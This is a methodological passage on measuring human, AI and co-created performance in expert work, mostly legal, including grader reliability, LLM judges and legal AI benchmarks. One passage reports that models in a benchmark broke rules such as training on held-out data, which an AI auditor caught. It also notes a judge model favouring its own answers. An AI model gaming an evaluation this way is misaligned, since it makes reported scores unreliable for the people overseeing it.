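### Tools, training and timing in the co-created arm

Letting participants choose their own tools shows how people work in practice, but makes it unclear which model the AI-alone arm should use. If participants use a weak free chatbot and the AI-alone arm has the best commercial model, synergy will look too low, because part of the gap comes from the difference between the models. Using the same tool in both arms solves this, though it may disadvantage people who are used to another. In the METR trial, Becker and colleagues allowed any tool and recorded screens, so they could at least report which models people used.

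Too little training lowers C. Only 44% of the METR developers had used the main AI code editor before, so the researchers gave live lessons and checked that everyone could use its basic functions. AI slowed developers who were new to the editor about as much as those who had used it before, so poor preparation is a less likely explanation for the slowdown.

Training can also inflate the estimate of augmentation if only one group gets it. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor and colleagues, 2025), a trial registered by economists at MIT and researchers at Google, gives the treatment group both an AI tool and lessons on using it for patent drafting. If the lessons also teach better drafting, part of the gain attributed to the tool will come from the lessons. The comparison is still useful in practice, since a firm would probably buy the two together. A third group with general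 drafting lessons and no AI would help separate the effect of the tool from that of the lessons.

The timing of AI use also matters. A lawyer who starts with a chatbot's solution to the wine auction may never consider a theory that the solution left out. One who writes a draft first and then asks the chatbot what is missing keeps an independent view, but may have too little time left to act on the reply. Averaging results from the two approaches could hide a large benefit from one and a loss from the other.

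Timestamped logs can record who did what, but people who write the first draft themselves may be better lawyers, so a fair comparison has to assign at random whether the person or the AI drafts first. The patent trial partly addresses this by testing two tasks separately, drafting new text and criticising an existing draft.

### What the AI gets when it works alone

The same model can score above or below the human baseline depending on its settings. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort. It scored 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum, on a scale where 1 means that a model uses computing as efficiently as the best experts. The intervals overlap, but a study that ran only the low setting would probably have greatly understated A.

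The AI-alone arm should use the same model as the participants, with the same settings, documents and search tools. If lawyers can upload a case file but the model working alone gets only a summary, its score, A, will be too low, and the comparison may show synergy where there is none.

Prompts need similar care, because a prompt that closely follows the grading criteria can favour the AI-alone arm, as may have happened in the German experiment. Researchers can reduce this advantage by giving participants the same prompt as an optional starting point. Researchers should also finish writing the prompt on practice tasks, because adjusting it after seeing scores on the real tasks inflates A.

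Reporting only the best of several attempts also raises A. If scores have a standard deviation of ten points across attempts, the best of six will be nearly 13 points above the average. If a person picks the best answer, the result is co-created work.

Automatic selection is fair if the rule doesn't use the final grade and the study counts the cost of every attempt. In one TasteVal analysis, the rule kept the run with the best score on practice data, and Jaffe and Sherburn then reported that run's score on separate test data.

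Output limits lower A when they cut an answer short, as happened to two of Gemini's German solutions. Refusals are harder to handle. Two of the leading models in TasteVal refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated those results as missing. Scoring every model and the experts on the other seven tasks barely changed the two models' results. But for an organisation that wants to hand over all eight kinds of work, a refusal is a failure and should lower A.

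Models can also break rules, which can make A too high if nobody checks. TasteVal forbade shortcuts such as training on data meant only for checking progress. An AI auditor examined every run, and the researchers confirmed its findings by hand and discarded the results that broke the rules.

### Tasks that are fair to both sides

If a task or its solution was in a model's training data, the model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. This raises A. It also raises C, but probably by less, since some participants will change the answer or ignore it. Substitution and augmentation then look too high and synergy too low. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new tasks and keep them secret so that the tasks stay useful for testing future models. Outsiders therefore can't inspect them, although the paper includes one discarded example in full.

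New tasks can leave out most of what makes a job difficult. The METR developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and they reported that AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they relied on. Such knowledge gives people no advantage on a made-up case that fits all the relevant facts on two pages, so the case will probably overstate how well AI could replace them at work.

TasteVal provides some evidence on how much a tidy task helps. In the normal version, models can check their progress with a scoring program. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed the program from four tasks, Opus 5.0's score on the efficiency scale fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. No experts tried the harder version, so people's scores might have fallen just as much.

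### Who does which task, and in what order

In a crossover design, people switch between conditions from task to task. Barry and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, registered a crossover trial with 153 law students randomly assigned to three groups. The students worked with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal assistant.

| Group | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
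|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No AI | Vincent | o1 | No AI | Vincent | o1 |
| B | o1 | No AI | Vincent | o1 | No AI | Vincent |
| C | Vincent | o1 | No AI | Vincent | o1 | No AI |

Every student works twice in each condition, and every task has 51 solutions from each condition, so a strong student or an easy task can't give any one condition an advantage. However, the conditions always follow each other in the same order, so unaided work always comes directly after work with o1, except on the first task. If students learn a good memo structure from o1 and reuse it, H rises and the trial understates what both tools add. Adding three groups that work through the conditions in reverse order would balance this out.

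Groups don't have to be the same size. The patent trial puts about twice as many lawyers in the AI group as in the control group, partly to meet Google's goals for attracting users. The uneven split doesn't bias the result, and with 300 lawyers, a split of 200 to 100 makes the confidence interval only about 6% wider than an even split would.

### Registering the plan and fixing the model

A team that measures accuracy, clarity and speed and then emphasises whichever improved will tend to overstate AI's benefit. Preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting data, makes this easier to detect. Barry and colleagues registered the law-student trial on 20 December 2024, more than six weeks after it ended. Autor and colleagues registered their trial three days after its start date. A plan published after a trial can't show that the outcomes were chosen in advance, though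 late registration isn't evidence that anyone changed the plan.

Commercial models may change during a study. If people work with a chatbot in March and the AI-alone arm uses an improved version in June, synergy will look too low. Researchers should use a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and otherwise run the arms at the same time.

Even if a study fixes the model version, that version soon becomes outdated. Developers in the METR trial completed most of their tasks in February and March 2025, and newer models had replaced the ones they used by the time the paper appeared in July. Rerunning only the AI-alone condition doesn't solve this, because comparing a new model's work with work that people produced with an older one measures the improvement in models more than the value of collaboration.

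### When people will not work without AI

METR began a follow-up trial in August 2025 and ran into a problem with the unaided condition. METR (2026) reported the following February that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason.

Random assignment can't correct for tasks that people removed before the assignment took place. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four, for an average saving of 23%. If the developer submits only the first six, even a perfectly run experiment will show a saving of 5%.

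More tasks dropped out after assignment because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of their no-AI tasks. If developers gave up on the hardest ones, the no-AI tasks that remained were too easy for a fair comparison, which made AI look less useful. In the original trial, developers failed to complete only seven tasks without AI and six with it, and excluding every developer who had left any task unfinished gave a similar slowdown of 21%.

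The ten developers who returned took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. That is plausible, but it assumes that people hold back the tasks where AI actually helps most, not just those where they expect it to. In the first trial, developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, but it slowed them down.

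The change from a slowdown to an apparent speedup doesn't reliably measure progress in AI. METR had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part and what they submitted. Developers running several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a single task had taken.

METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. Higher pay for a short, intensive trial might persuade more people to agree to work without AI, at greater cost. Giving developers set tasks would stop them from holding any back, but the work would be less realistic than their own projects. Assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI would make developers less selective about tasks, but could drive away even more people who dislike working without it.

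Studies of legal opinions or business reports can use set tasks more easily, since participants rarely bring their own. But participants still have to finish the tasks, and the German participants' reluctance to solve cases unaided suggests that getting people to do so isn't only a problem in programming studies.

### A comparison partly from memory

*Dr. Claw* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a workspace of the same name that organises AI agents for research. Seven PhD-level researchers in AI compared it with using no AI and with using general chatbots. The study timed the researchers as they worked with Dr. Claw, but for the other two conditions it relied on their reports of how long a task from the past month had taken. Dr. Claw came out fastest and received the highest ratings.

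The recalled tasks were different pieces of work, and nobody can randomly assign past work to a condition. Memory is also a poor measure of what AI adds. After their trial, the METR developers still believed that AI had cut their completion time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. If Dr. Claw's users liked the tool and remembered their earlier work as slower than it was, the study's estimate of the time saved is too high. Blind raters scored the finished work, but their scores can't correct for differences between the tasks or errors in remembered time.

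Several results are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.0469. That is the lowest value the study's test can produce with seven people and three comparisons, and it means that all seven people's results differed in the same direction. Shared enthusiasm for a new tool could produce the same agreement. Song and colleagues call the statistics exploratory and acknowledge the recall problem, much of which they could have avoided by timing the same seven people on randomly assigned tasks in all three conditions.

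### A checklist for any such study

- Would a client hire the people in the unaided arm for this work, and is the baseline their average or their best attempt?
- Did both human arms have the same pay, time and sources, and did anyone check the unaided arm for AI use?
- How many people offered AI actually used it, and does the main result describe the offer or the use?
- Did the AI working alone have the same model, settings and documents as the participants?
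- Who wrote its prompt, how many attempts did it get, and how did the study choose among them?
- Could the tasks have been in the training data, and do they leave out context that a professional would have?
- Did chance decide which tasks people did with AI, and how many did they hold back, skip or abandon in each arm?
- Did the researchers measure every condition in the same way, without relying on memory?
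- Did they publish their plan before collecting data, and do they name the exact model version?

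## Grading expert work that has no single right answer

Even when all three conditions are fair, someone has to judge each piece of work, and two competent lawyers can give the same solution to the wine auction very different marks. A comparison therefore needs enough grades to average out such differences, and a grading method that doesn't favour one kind of author.

### Rubric scores and side-by-side preferences

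A grader with a rubric scores each answer on its own. In a side-by-side comparison, the grader reads two answers to the same task and picks the better one. The share of comparisons that one source wins is its win rate. Rubric scores show where an answer is weak and whether it is good enough to use, which comparisons can't show, since the better of two bad answers still wins. But comparisons let graders consider qualities that nobody thought to list, and a very strict grader doesn't skew the result, because both answers are judged equally strictly.

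Pairwise comparisons and average scores can disagree about who did better. Suppose an AI's legal opinions score five points higher than a lawyer's in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth the AI relies on a repealed statute and scores 60 points lower. The AI wins 90% of the comparisons, yet its average is 1.5 points below the lawyer's (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 60 = −1.5).

An average can also hide a rare but serious error. If nineteen of twenty AI opinions score 80 and one scores zero, the average is 76, but many clients would still prefer a lawyer who scores 74 every time. One remedy is to count serious errors separately, as Salinas and colleagues did by also having their professors flag harmful answers. This takes many texts, because finding no serious errors in fifteen is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

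*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to mark AI answers to 615 questions from business-school cases against checklists based on the instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% with partial credit but met every criterion on only 49.6% of the questions. The stricter figure depends heavily on the length of the checklist. If a model met each criterion 88.4% of the time and its misses were independent, it would meet all six criteria on a six-item checklist only 48% of the time (0.884⁶). A missed criterion may also be a small omission rather than a serious error.

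Under the German rubric, graders can accept a different result if it is well argued, and they should not penalize the same mistake twice. For example, if a student wrongly decides that the raised hand was not an offer, the grader assesses the rest of the solution as if that decision were correct.

### How much experts disagree

In a 2024 study that Nagl and colleagues cite, Clemens Hufeld measured how much graders disagree by having 23 people grade 15 beginner-level German law exams on the 18-point scale. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, more than the gap between a bare pass (4 points) and a distinction (10 points). Only 42% of grades were within one point of the answer's average grade.

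The range of grades is a poor way to compare studies because it grows with the number of graders. If grades follow a bell curve, 23 graders will span about 3.9 standard deviations on average, and three graders about 1.7. Hufeld's range therefore implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points between graders. In the German experiment, three blind graders marked each solution and their grades spanned 5.2 points on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. Nagl and colleagues describe this spread as within the range Hufeld found, but measured by standard deviation, their graders disagreed nearly twice as much. Their cases were harder than beginner exams, which may explain some of the difference.

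For scores, a common measure of inter-rater agreement is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the texts rather than between the graders. A value of 1 means the graders agree perfectly, and 0 means their marks can't be used to tell which text is better. The value for a single blind grader in the German experiment was 0.63.

### What averaging several graders gains

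Averaging cancels out part of each grader's error. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k graders from the reliability r of one:

Reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.63 and three graders, this gives 1.89 / 2.26 = 0.84, exactly what Nagl and colleagues report for their panel.

| Graders per text | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
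| 3 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.94 |

Going from one grader to three helps much more than going from eight to ten. The formula assumes that graders make independent errors. If they all overrate long answers, averaging their marks will not remove that bias.

Agreement between graders can also differ by kind of work. A single German grader had a reliability of 0.46 for co-created solutions, compared with 0.71 for unaided and 0.69 for AI-written ones. By the formula, it would take about six graders to mark co-created work as reliably as three marked the whole set. These figures are rough because there were only fifteen texts of each kind.

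Noisy grading doesn't bias the difference between two averages, as long as every grader marks a similar mix of texts from each arm. But it makes standardised effects look smaller, because it increases the spread of scores. A true effect size of 1.0 would appear as about 0.79 with one grader (the square root of 0.63) and 0.92 with three.

If researchers can collect ninety marks, they will usually get the most precise averages by grading ninety texts once each. Grading thirty texts three times each would make the confidence interval about 1.5 times as wide. But texts are expensive when each takes a lawyer two hours to write, and researchers need to grade some texts more than once to measure how reliable the marks are.

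### What graders do when they know the author

In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) had 75 lawyers and law students rate the correctness and language of legal documents labelled as written by a person or by AI. The participants clearly preferred documents they believed a person had written. Telling graders who wrote the work would therefore tend to lower the AI-alone score, A, and understate substitution. The co-created score might also fall if graders knew which lawyers had used a chatbot.

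Blind grading hides whether work came from a person or AI, but graders may still guess. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 recent studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated content. Only two of 24 estimates for text were clearly better than chance. In studies of application statements, academic manuscripts and essays, people were right 58% of the time on average.

Those two successes out of 24 probably understate how well people can recognise AI text. Ramos calculated each confidence interval from the number of raters, however many texts they had judged, so a study with few raters could rarely count as clearly better than chance. Two poetry experts both identified an AI poem, but the interval for two out of two runs from about 34% to 100%. In another study, two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme recognised AI-written statements with 97% and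 99% accuracy. A few experienced graders may therefore be able to tell which work is AI-written despite blinding, even if most people can't.

Graders who are biased against AI distort the comparison only a little if they are bad at guessing which texts an AI wrote. Suppose they take ten points off any text they think an AI wrote, and guess correctly 58% of the time for both kinds of text. They would penalise 58% of AI texts and 42% of human ones, so the AI average would fall by only 1.6 points relative to the human average. At 98% accuracy, it would fall by 9.6 points, close to the 10 points it would fall if the texts were labelled.

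People also guess better when they know AI might be involved. In one small study in the review, people identified their chat partner correctly 85% of the time if they knew it might be an AI, and 52% of the time if they didn't. After grading is finished, researchers can ask graders to guess who wrote each text, and can then report the share of correct guesses for each arm.

### Removing the clues, and what goes with them

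Graders can often recognise AI texts by their length, headings and bullet points, or an opening remark to the user. In the German experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an average of 2,355 words per case and Claude Opus 4.7 only 1,422, though Opus scored ten points higher. A grader might have recognised the author from the length without learning much about the quality.

Some clues are easy to prevent. The prompt in that experiment told the models to write continuous prose, leave out remarks about their own work and not mention being an AI. Researchers can also give all arms the same template and word limit, or convert every text to the same font and heading style before grading.

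Each measure for hiding a text's origin can also remove some of the quality a client would pay for. Clear headings help a reader find the argument about mistake in a legal opinion, and five of the German rubric's 100 points are for organisation. A strict word limit hurts an author who would have used the space to discuss a second theory. Having another AI rewrite all the texts in one style would hide their origin better, but it might also repair weak arguments or introduce new errors.

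Researchers can instead leave the texts unchanged and adjust the scores for length. Suppose AI opinions are 1,000 words longer than lawyers' and score ten points higher. If each additional 500 words is associated with two more points among texts from the same arm, the adjusted gap is six points. This adjustment is fair if graders are just impressed by length, but it removes real quality if the longer opinions cover more of the law. A study can report both gaps, since the raw gap describes the work as a client would receive it and the difference between the two shows how much might depend on length.

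### Using an LLM as the grader

LLM judges make large studies practical. Nagl and colleagues needed 180 human reviews to cover 45 solutions, whereas LLM judges marked more than 13,000 AI answers across the whole benchmark. LLM judges are also consistent. When GPT-5.4-mini graded the same AI solutions three times, its scores for each typically varied by about 3.5 points, though consistent scores can still be wrong.

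The usual check is to compare the judge with human graders, which gave the correlation of 0.76 on thirty unaided and co-created solutions. For comparison, given the reliabilities above, one human grader's marks should correlate at about √(0.63 × 0.84) = 0.73 with the average of three others. The judge therefore did about as well as an additional human grader.

For pass or fail, the study reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

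Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge and the graders each passed three-quarters of the texts, they would agree 62.5% of the time by chance (0.75² + 0.25²). The reported kappa of 0.60 would then mean that they agreed on 85% of the texts. Disagreement on the other 15% could matter a good deal in an exam that decides who may become a lawyer.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a grader

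*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether an LLM judge is good enough to replace a human grader, which a correlation doesn't settle. The test leaves out one human grader at a time and checks whether the judge or the omitted grader agrees more closely with the remaining graders.

Suppose three graders give a solution to the wine auction 55, 62 and 70 points, and the judge gives it 60. The distance in the table is the root mean square difference from the other two graders' marks.

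| Grader left out | Grader's mark | Grader's distance | Judge's distance | Who is closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 11.7 | 7.2 | Judge |
| Second | 62 | 7.5 | 7.9 | Grader |
| Third | 70 | 12.0 | 3.8 | Judge |

The researchers repeat this for every text and calculate, for each grader, the share of texts on which the judge is at least as close and the share on which the grader is. The judge beats a grader if the data show that

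judge's share > grader's share − ε

The allowance ε reflects the higher cost of human grading. Nagl and colleagues used 0.15 for their blind graders, most of whom were around the level of the first state exam. With that allowance and enough texts, a judge that is closer on only 45% of texts can beat a grader who is closer on 55%. A judge that passes the test is therefore good enough given its lower cost, but may still be somewhat worse than a person.

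A significance test for each grader checks whether the judge's result could be luck. Running several tests raises the chance of a lucky win, so a correction makes each win harder to obtain. The winning rate is the share of graders the judge beats, and the judge passes if this rate is at least 0.5. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three graders and 50 to 100 texts.

### The German judge on human and AI texts

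GPT-5.4-mini beat three of the five blind graders on the thirty solutions people had submitted, a winning rate of 0.60, but none on the fifteen AI-written solutions. Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the model's marks or the graders' marks were closer to those of the person who had created each case, with an allowance of 0.20. The winning rates were again 0.60 and 0.00.

Part of the fall comes from having fewer AI texts. One grader had marked only seven of them. Even if the judge had been closer on all seven, the p-value would have been 0.008 (1/2⁷), above the 0.0044 that the correction requires when the judge beats only one grader. The judge beat one grader by being closer on 62% of 21 human-submitted texts, but did not beat another despite being closer on 67% of nine AI texts.

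But there are also signs that the judge really was worse at grading AI work. The average share of texts on which it was at least as close as a blind grader fell from 0.62 to 0.41, and a smaller sample doesn't bias that figure. Its correlation with the human average on AI texts was 0.64, compared with about 0.77 expected for one more human grader. Fifteen texts are too few to be sure of either difference.

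Five graders are too few to establish much, even on the human-submitted texts, because the winning rate can move only in steps of 0.20 and its 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.95. The case creators also knew where the texts came from, so the tests against their marks have the labelling problem that Harasta and colleagues found.

The difference between human-submitted and AI texts matters for a three-way comparison because only augmentation always compares human-submitted texts with each other. If a judge grades AI texts more generously, this biases the estimate of substitution, and also that of synergy when the AI alone does better than people alone.

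Nagl and colleagues tested six judges. In this table, a judge's error is its average mark minus the blind graders' average, in points out of 100. A judge's tilt is its error on AI texts minus its error on human-submitted texts.

| Judge | Error, human-submitted | Error, AI-written | Tilt towards AI | Graders beaten, human-submitted | Graders beaten, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
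| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 | +3.4 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +2.1 | +5.8 | +3.7 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.9 | +6.3 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +8.7 | +16.7 | +8.0 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | +18.2 | +11.4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Five of the six judges scored AI texts more generously. A judge with Gemini's bias could produce a synergy estimate of about −11 even if co-created and AI-alone work were equally good. Because co-created texts often contain AI writing, such a judge might also score them too high and exaggerate augmentation.

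GPT-5.4-mini, the judge used for the study's main results, has almost no measured tilt. But its errors on single texts vary so much that the 95% range for its tilt extends about ten points in either direction. The experiment's synergy estimates were three or four points below zero, so a tilt within that range could account for them by itself.

Researchers can correct a judge's known bias by subtracting its average error separately for each kind of work. A judge that is consistently generous may therefore be more useful than one that is unbiased on average but erratic. Gemini overrated AI texts by a similar amount each time, so the correction to its scores for them is uncertain by about five points either way, compared with nine for GPT-5.4-mini. More blind human grading in each arm would narrow both ranges.

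A judge can also favour its own solutions. GPT-5.4-mini was both the main judge and one of the twelve AI systems being graded, and it rated its own solutions 2.5 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The other five judges all rated DeepSeek higher, by 5 to 11 points. GPT-5.4-mini did not similarly favour GPT-5.4, the larger model from the same company. Even so, it is safer to use a judge that isn't also being graded.

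### A version for changing panels of graders

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), a team that includes all three inventors of the original test, developed a successor to it. They say the original requires the same graders to mark every text. The German experiment did not meet this requirement, because each solution was marked by only three of its five blind graders.

The new test draws three human marks for each text, replaces one at random with the judge's mark, and measures how well the three agree before and after. It repeats this many times with different random samples of texts. By default, the judge passes if the data show that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. In trials with 18 LLMs and 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of the combinations tested, and in 47% when each used its best prompt.

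About 100 texts are often enough. The German experiment has the necessary three marks per text but only 45 texts, and a three-way study would ideally have 100 of each kind. The new test also can't detect a bias that people share. If human graders and the judge all overrate polished writing, the judge's marks will closely match theirs.

### Judges of office work, patents and court rulings

OpenAI's GDPval (2025), a benchmark of office tasks, used side-by-side comparisons. Its automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random choices would agree about half the time, so the grader's agreement above chance was roughly three-quarters of the experts'.

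These percentages don't show which side benefits from the disagreements. Suppose experts prefer the AI's work in 50 of 100 pairs, and the automated grader disagrees with them on 34. If the grader picks the AI's work in 22 of those 34 pairs and the human's in 12, the AI's win rate rises from 50% to 60%.

*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge with a professional patent attorney on 22 drafts, each scored from 1 to 10.

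| Quality scored | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's score minus the attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.83 | +2.6 |
| Technical disclosure | 0.62 | +3.4 |
| Readiness for filing | 0.21 | +1.6 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.1 |
| Resilience in examination | 0.04 | +1.6 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.9 |

The fairly good overall correlation between the judge's and the attorney's scores comes mostly from the figures and the technical disclosure. Their scores for the claims, which define what the patent protects, are almost uncorrelated. That may be partly because the attorney gave nearly all the drafts similar marks for claims, which left little variation to predict. The judge's claim scores differed from the attorney's by only 0.3 points on average. Because only one attorney graded the drafts, we also can't tell how well two attorneys would have agreed.

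The judge scored most AI drafts higher than those of a skilled human drafter, particularly on disclosure and figures. Its scores also exceeded the attorney's by the most on those two qualities. Unless it inflated the human drafts' scores equally, some of the AI's lead is a grading error. Koike-Akino and colleagues also let the AI revise its drafts using the judge's feedback, which raised one configuration's score from 5.43 to 6.71 in four rounds. Revising without the feedback raised it to 6.33. The extra gain could reflect better patents or a closer fit to how the judge scores, and telling these apart would require the attorney's scores for the revised drafts.

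*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI models on the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models had the same time limits as the candidates, and the official committee graded their written rulings. No model passed the written part, where the faults included wrong citations and weak legal argument. GPT-4o also graded the rulings, and its marks often differed from the committee's.

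GPT-4o graded using the official criteria, which give 60 of 100 points for legal provisions and factual analysis and 40 for construction, language and style. A fluent ruling based on the wrong law could therefore still earn many points. Karp and colleagues describe giving GPT-4o only instructions and the answer, so it probably had to check citations from memory. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4o, and a grading model with access to the statutes could look up the provisions.

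The committee is not a perfect standard either. It graded the AI rulings after the real candidates had finished, so its members probably knew that a machine had written them. If they preferred human work, as the 75 lawyers and students did, that preference caused some of the gap between their grades and the LLM judge's. Mixing the AI rulings in with the candidates' before grading would have avoided this.

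## AI answers against lawyers' answers

Salinas and colleagues avoided the bias that may have hurt the AI rulings in Poland, because their professors didn't know who had written each answer. The AI's 75% win rate is strong evidence that it can match unaided experts at short answers to students' questions. Comparisons in legal research, contract drafting and consumer law have been more mixed, with people doing better on some of the work in each.

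### Short answers to contract-law questions

Sixteen professors from fourteen US law schools wrote questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers selected forty. Ten were about a particular case or statute, ten about a doctrine, ten about an invented situation and ten about policy. In one invented situation, someone offers $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then revokes the offer through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there. The student asks whether the winner can still claim the prize.

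Each professor answered ten questions from colleagues, with instructions to spend at most three minutes writing each answer and to do no research. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all forty questions, as did NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the casebook all sixteen professors teach from. Both systems were prompted to act as a contracts professor, answer briefly and directly, and avoid bullet points.

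The professors then compared pairs of answers, 2,918 in all, and chose the one they would rather give a student. No professor judged their own answers. They preferred Gemini's answer to a professor's in 75.9% of comparisons, and NotebookLM's in 74.8%. Results were similar for all four kinds of question. Every professor preferred the AI answers overall, though one did so in only 56% of pairs.

The study was meant to go beyond questions with a single right answer, but the professors labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer, including eight of the ten invented situations. They labelled the law as vague or unsettled for only ten questions. The AI did about as well on those, but ten questions is a small sample for drawing conclusions about legal judgement.

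Judges flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12.1% of professors' answers as bad enough to hinder a student's learning. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to nearly 40%, so a few people account for much of the difference. Each professor gave about ten answers, so chance probably exaggerated both ends of that range.

In trial runs, judges took about 45 seconds per pair, roughly the time it takes to read two 90-word answers. That left little time to check a rule they didn't remember, which may have favored answers that were fluent but slightly wrong. However, judges saw all their pairs for one question in a row, so they had some time to learn the issue.

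### Length, style and the best professor

The prompts specified a length of 50 to 108 words, based on sample answers from the professors, so that the AI wouldn't win just by writing more. Longer answers still did better. An answer one standard deviation longer than the competing answer (on a logarithmic scale) had about 1.9 times the odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

Salinas and colleagues then used length and six other features, including readability and confidence of tone, to predict how often the AI should win. The AI won more often than predicted, so these features don't fully explain its lead. But they are simple measures based on wording and sentence structure, and may miss other kinds of polish that impress a reader.

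The best professor won 51% of comparisons with the two AI systems, and the weakest won 3%. A statistical model that estimates each author's strength from all the comparisons ranked Gemini first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third, though the gap between the first two was not statistically significant. The 51% probably slightly overstates the best professor's strength, because it is the highest of sixteen results.

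Access to the casebook did not help NotebookLM, which did worse than Gemini even on questions whose answers are in the casebook. Salinas and colleagues suggest that the long text may have interfered with NotebookLM's answers, or that Gemini was already good enough at first-year contract law without it.

### Legal research and other law-firm tasks

Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, published its first comparison of AI tools with lawyers in February 2025. LawNext's *Legal AI tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark study* (2025) reports that the study used more than 500 samples of work from US law firms. An automated system graded the answers against reference answers. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) gives the results for seven tasks.

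The best AI tool beat the lawyers on four tasks: answering questions about documents (94.8% against 70.1%), extracting data, summarising documents and analysing transcripts. The best tool and the lawyers tied at 80.2% on putting events in order. Lawyers did better at marking changes to a contract, where they scored 79.7%, and at research in EDGAR, a US database of company filings. Only one tool attempted the EDGAR task, and it scored 55.2% against the lawyers' 70.1%.

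Vendors chose which tasks their tools would attempt and could withdraw before publication. LexisNexis withdrew after the report was written, and told Artificial Lawyer that a product upgrade had made the results out of date. Whatever its reason, letting vendors withdraw tends to raise the published AI scores, because companies have more reason to withdraw when their tools score badly.

Vals AI published a separate *VLAIR* report on legal research in October 2025. Three legal AI products, ChatGPT, and lawyers from a US firm answered the same 200 questions about US law. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and readiness to send for 10%.

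The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, Alexi, one of the legal products, scored 80% and the lawyers 71%, according to its announcement on Business Wire. Chance could explain part of these gaps. If the difference between a product's score and the lawyers' score on each question had a standard deviation of 35 points, the 95% interval around the average difference would extend about five points either way. The weakest product's five-point lead would then be barely distinguishable from zero.

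Some of the other published figures are hard to reconcile with these averages. Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of nine points on the questions where they did better. Together these figures would give an overall gap of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the averages differ by only five to nine points. The margins must come from a different calculation, so the overall averages are safer to use.

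Lawyers did better on four of the ten question types. One question was whether California law gives a buyer a right to cancel or to triple damages if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised this as a securities question and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some treated it as a real estate question.

A question about whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate nonprofit organisations had the opposite result. The AI products scored 80% to 100% for explaining the general rule and its exceptions. The lawyers scored 18% because they left out the exceptions and cited a weak case.

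Lawyers also received fewer zeros, the mark for an answer that was wrong or missing. They more often gave correct but incomplete answers, which earned partial credit. A client who mainly fears a wrong answer might therefore prefer the lawyers despite their lower average score. But some of the AI zeros were for answers missing because of technical failures, and these are less dangerous than confident wrong answers.

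At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vals AI discloses that at least one of the four participating companies is its customer.

### Contract drafts

In September 2025, Anna Guo and four colleagues published a comparison of contract drafts for LegalBenchmarks.ai. LawNext reports that thirteen AI tools and a group of in-house lawyers worked on the same thirty tasks. The main measure was the share of drafts that were reliable, meaning factually accurate and legally adequate. LLMs graded the clear cases and people graded the difficult ones, according to HumanSignal, which supplied the grading software.

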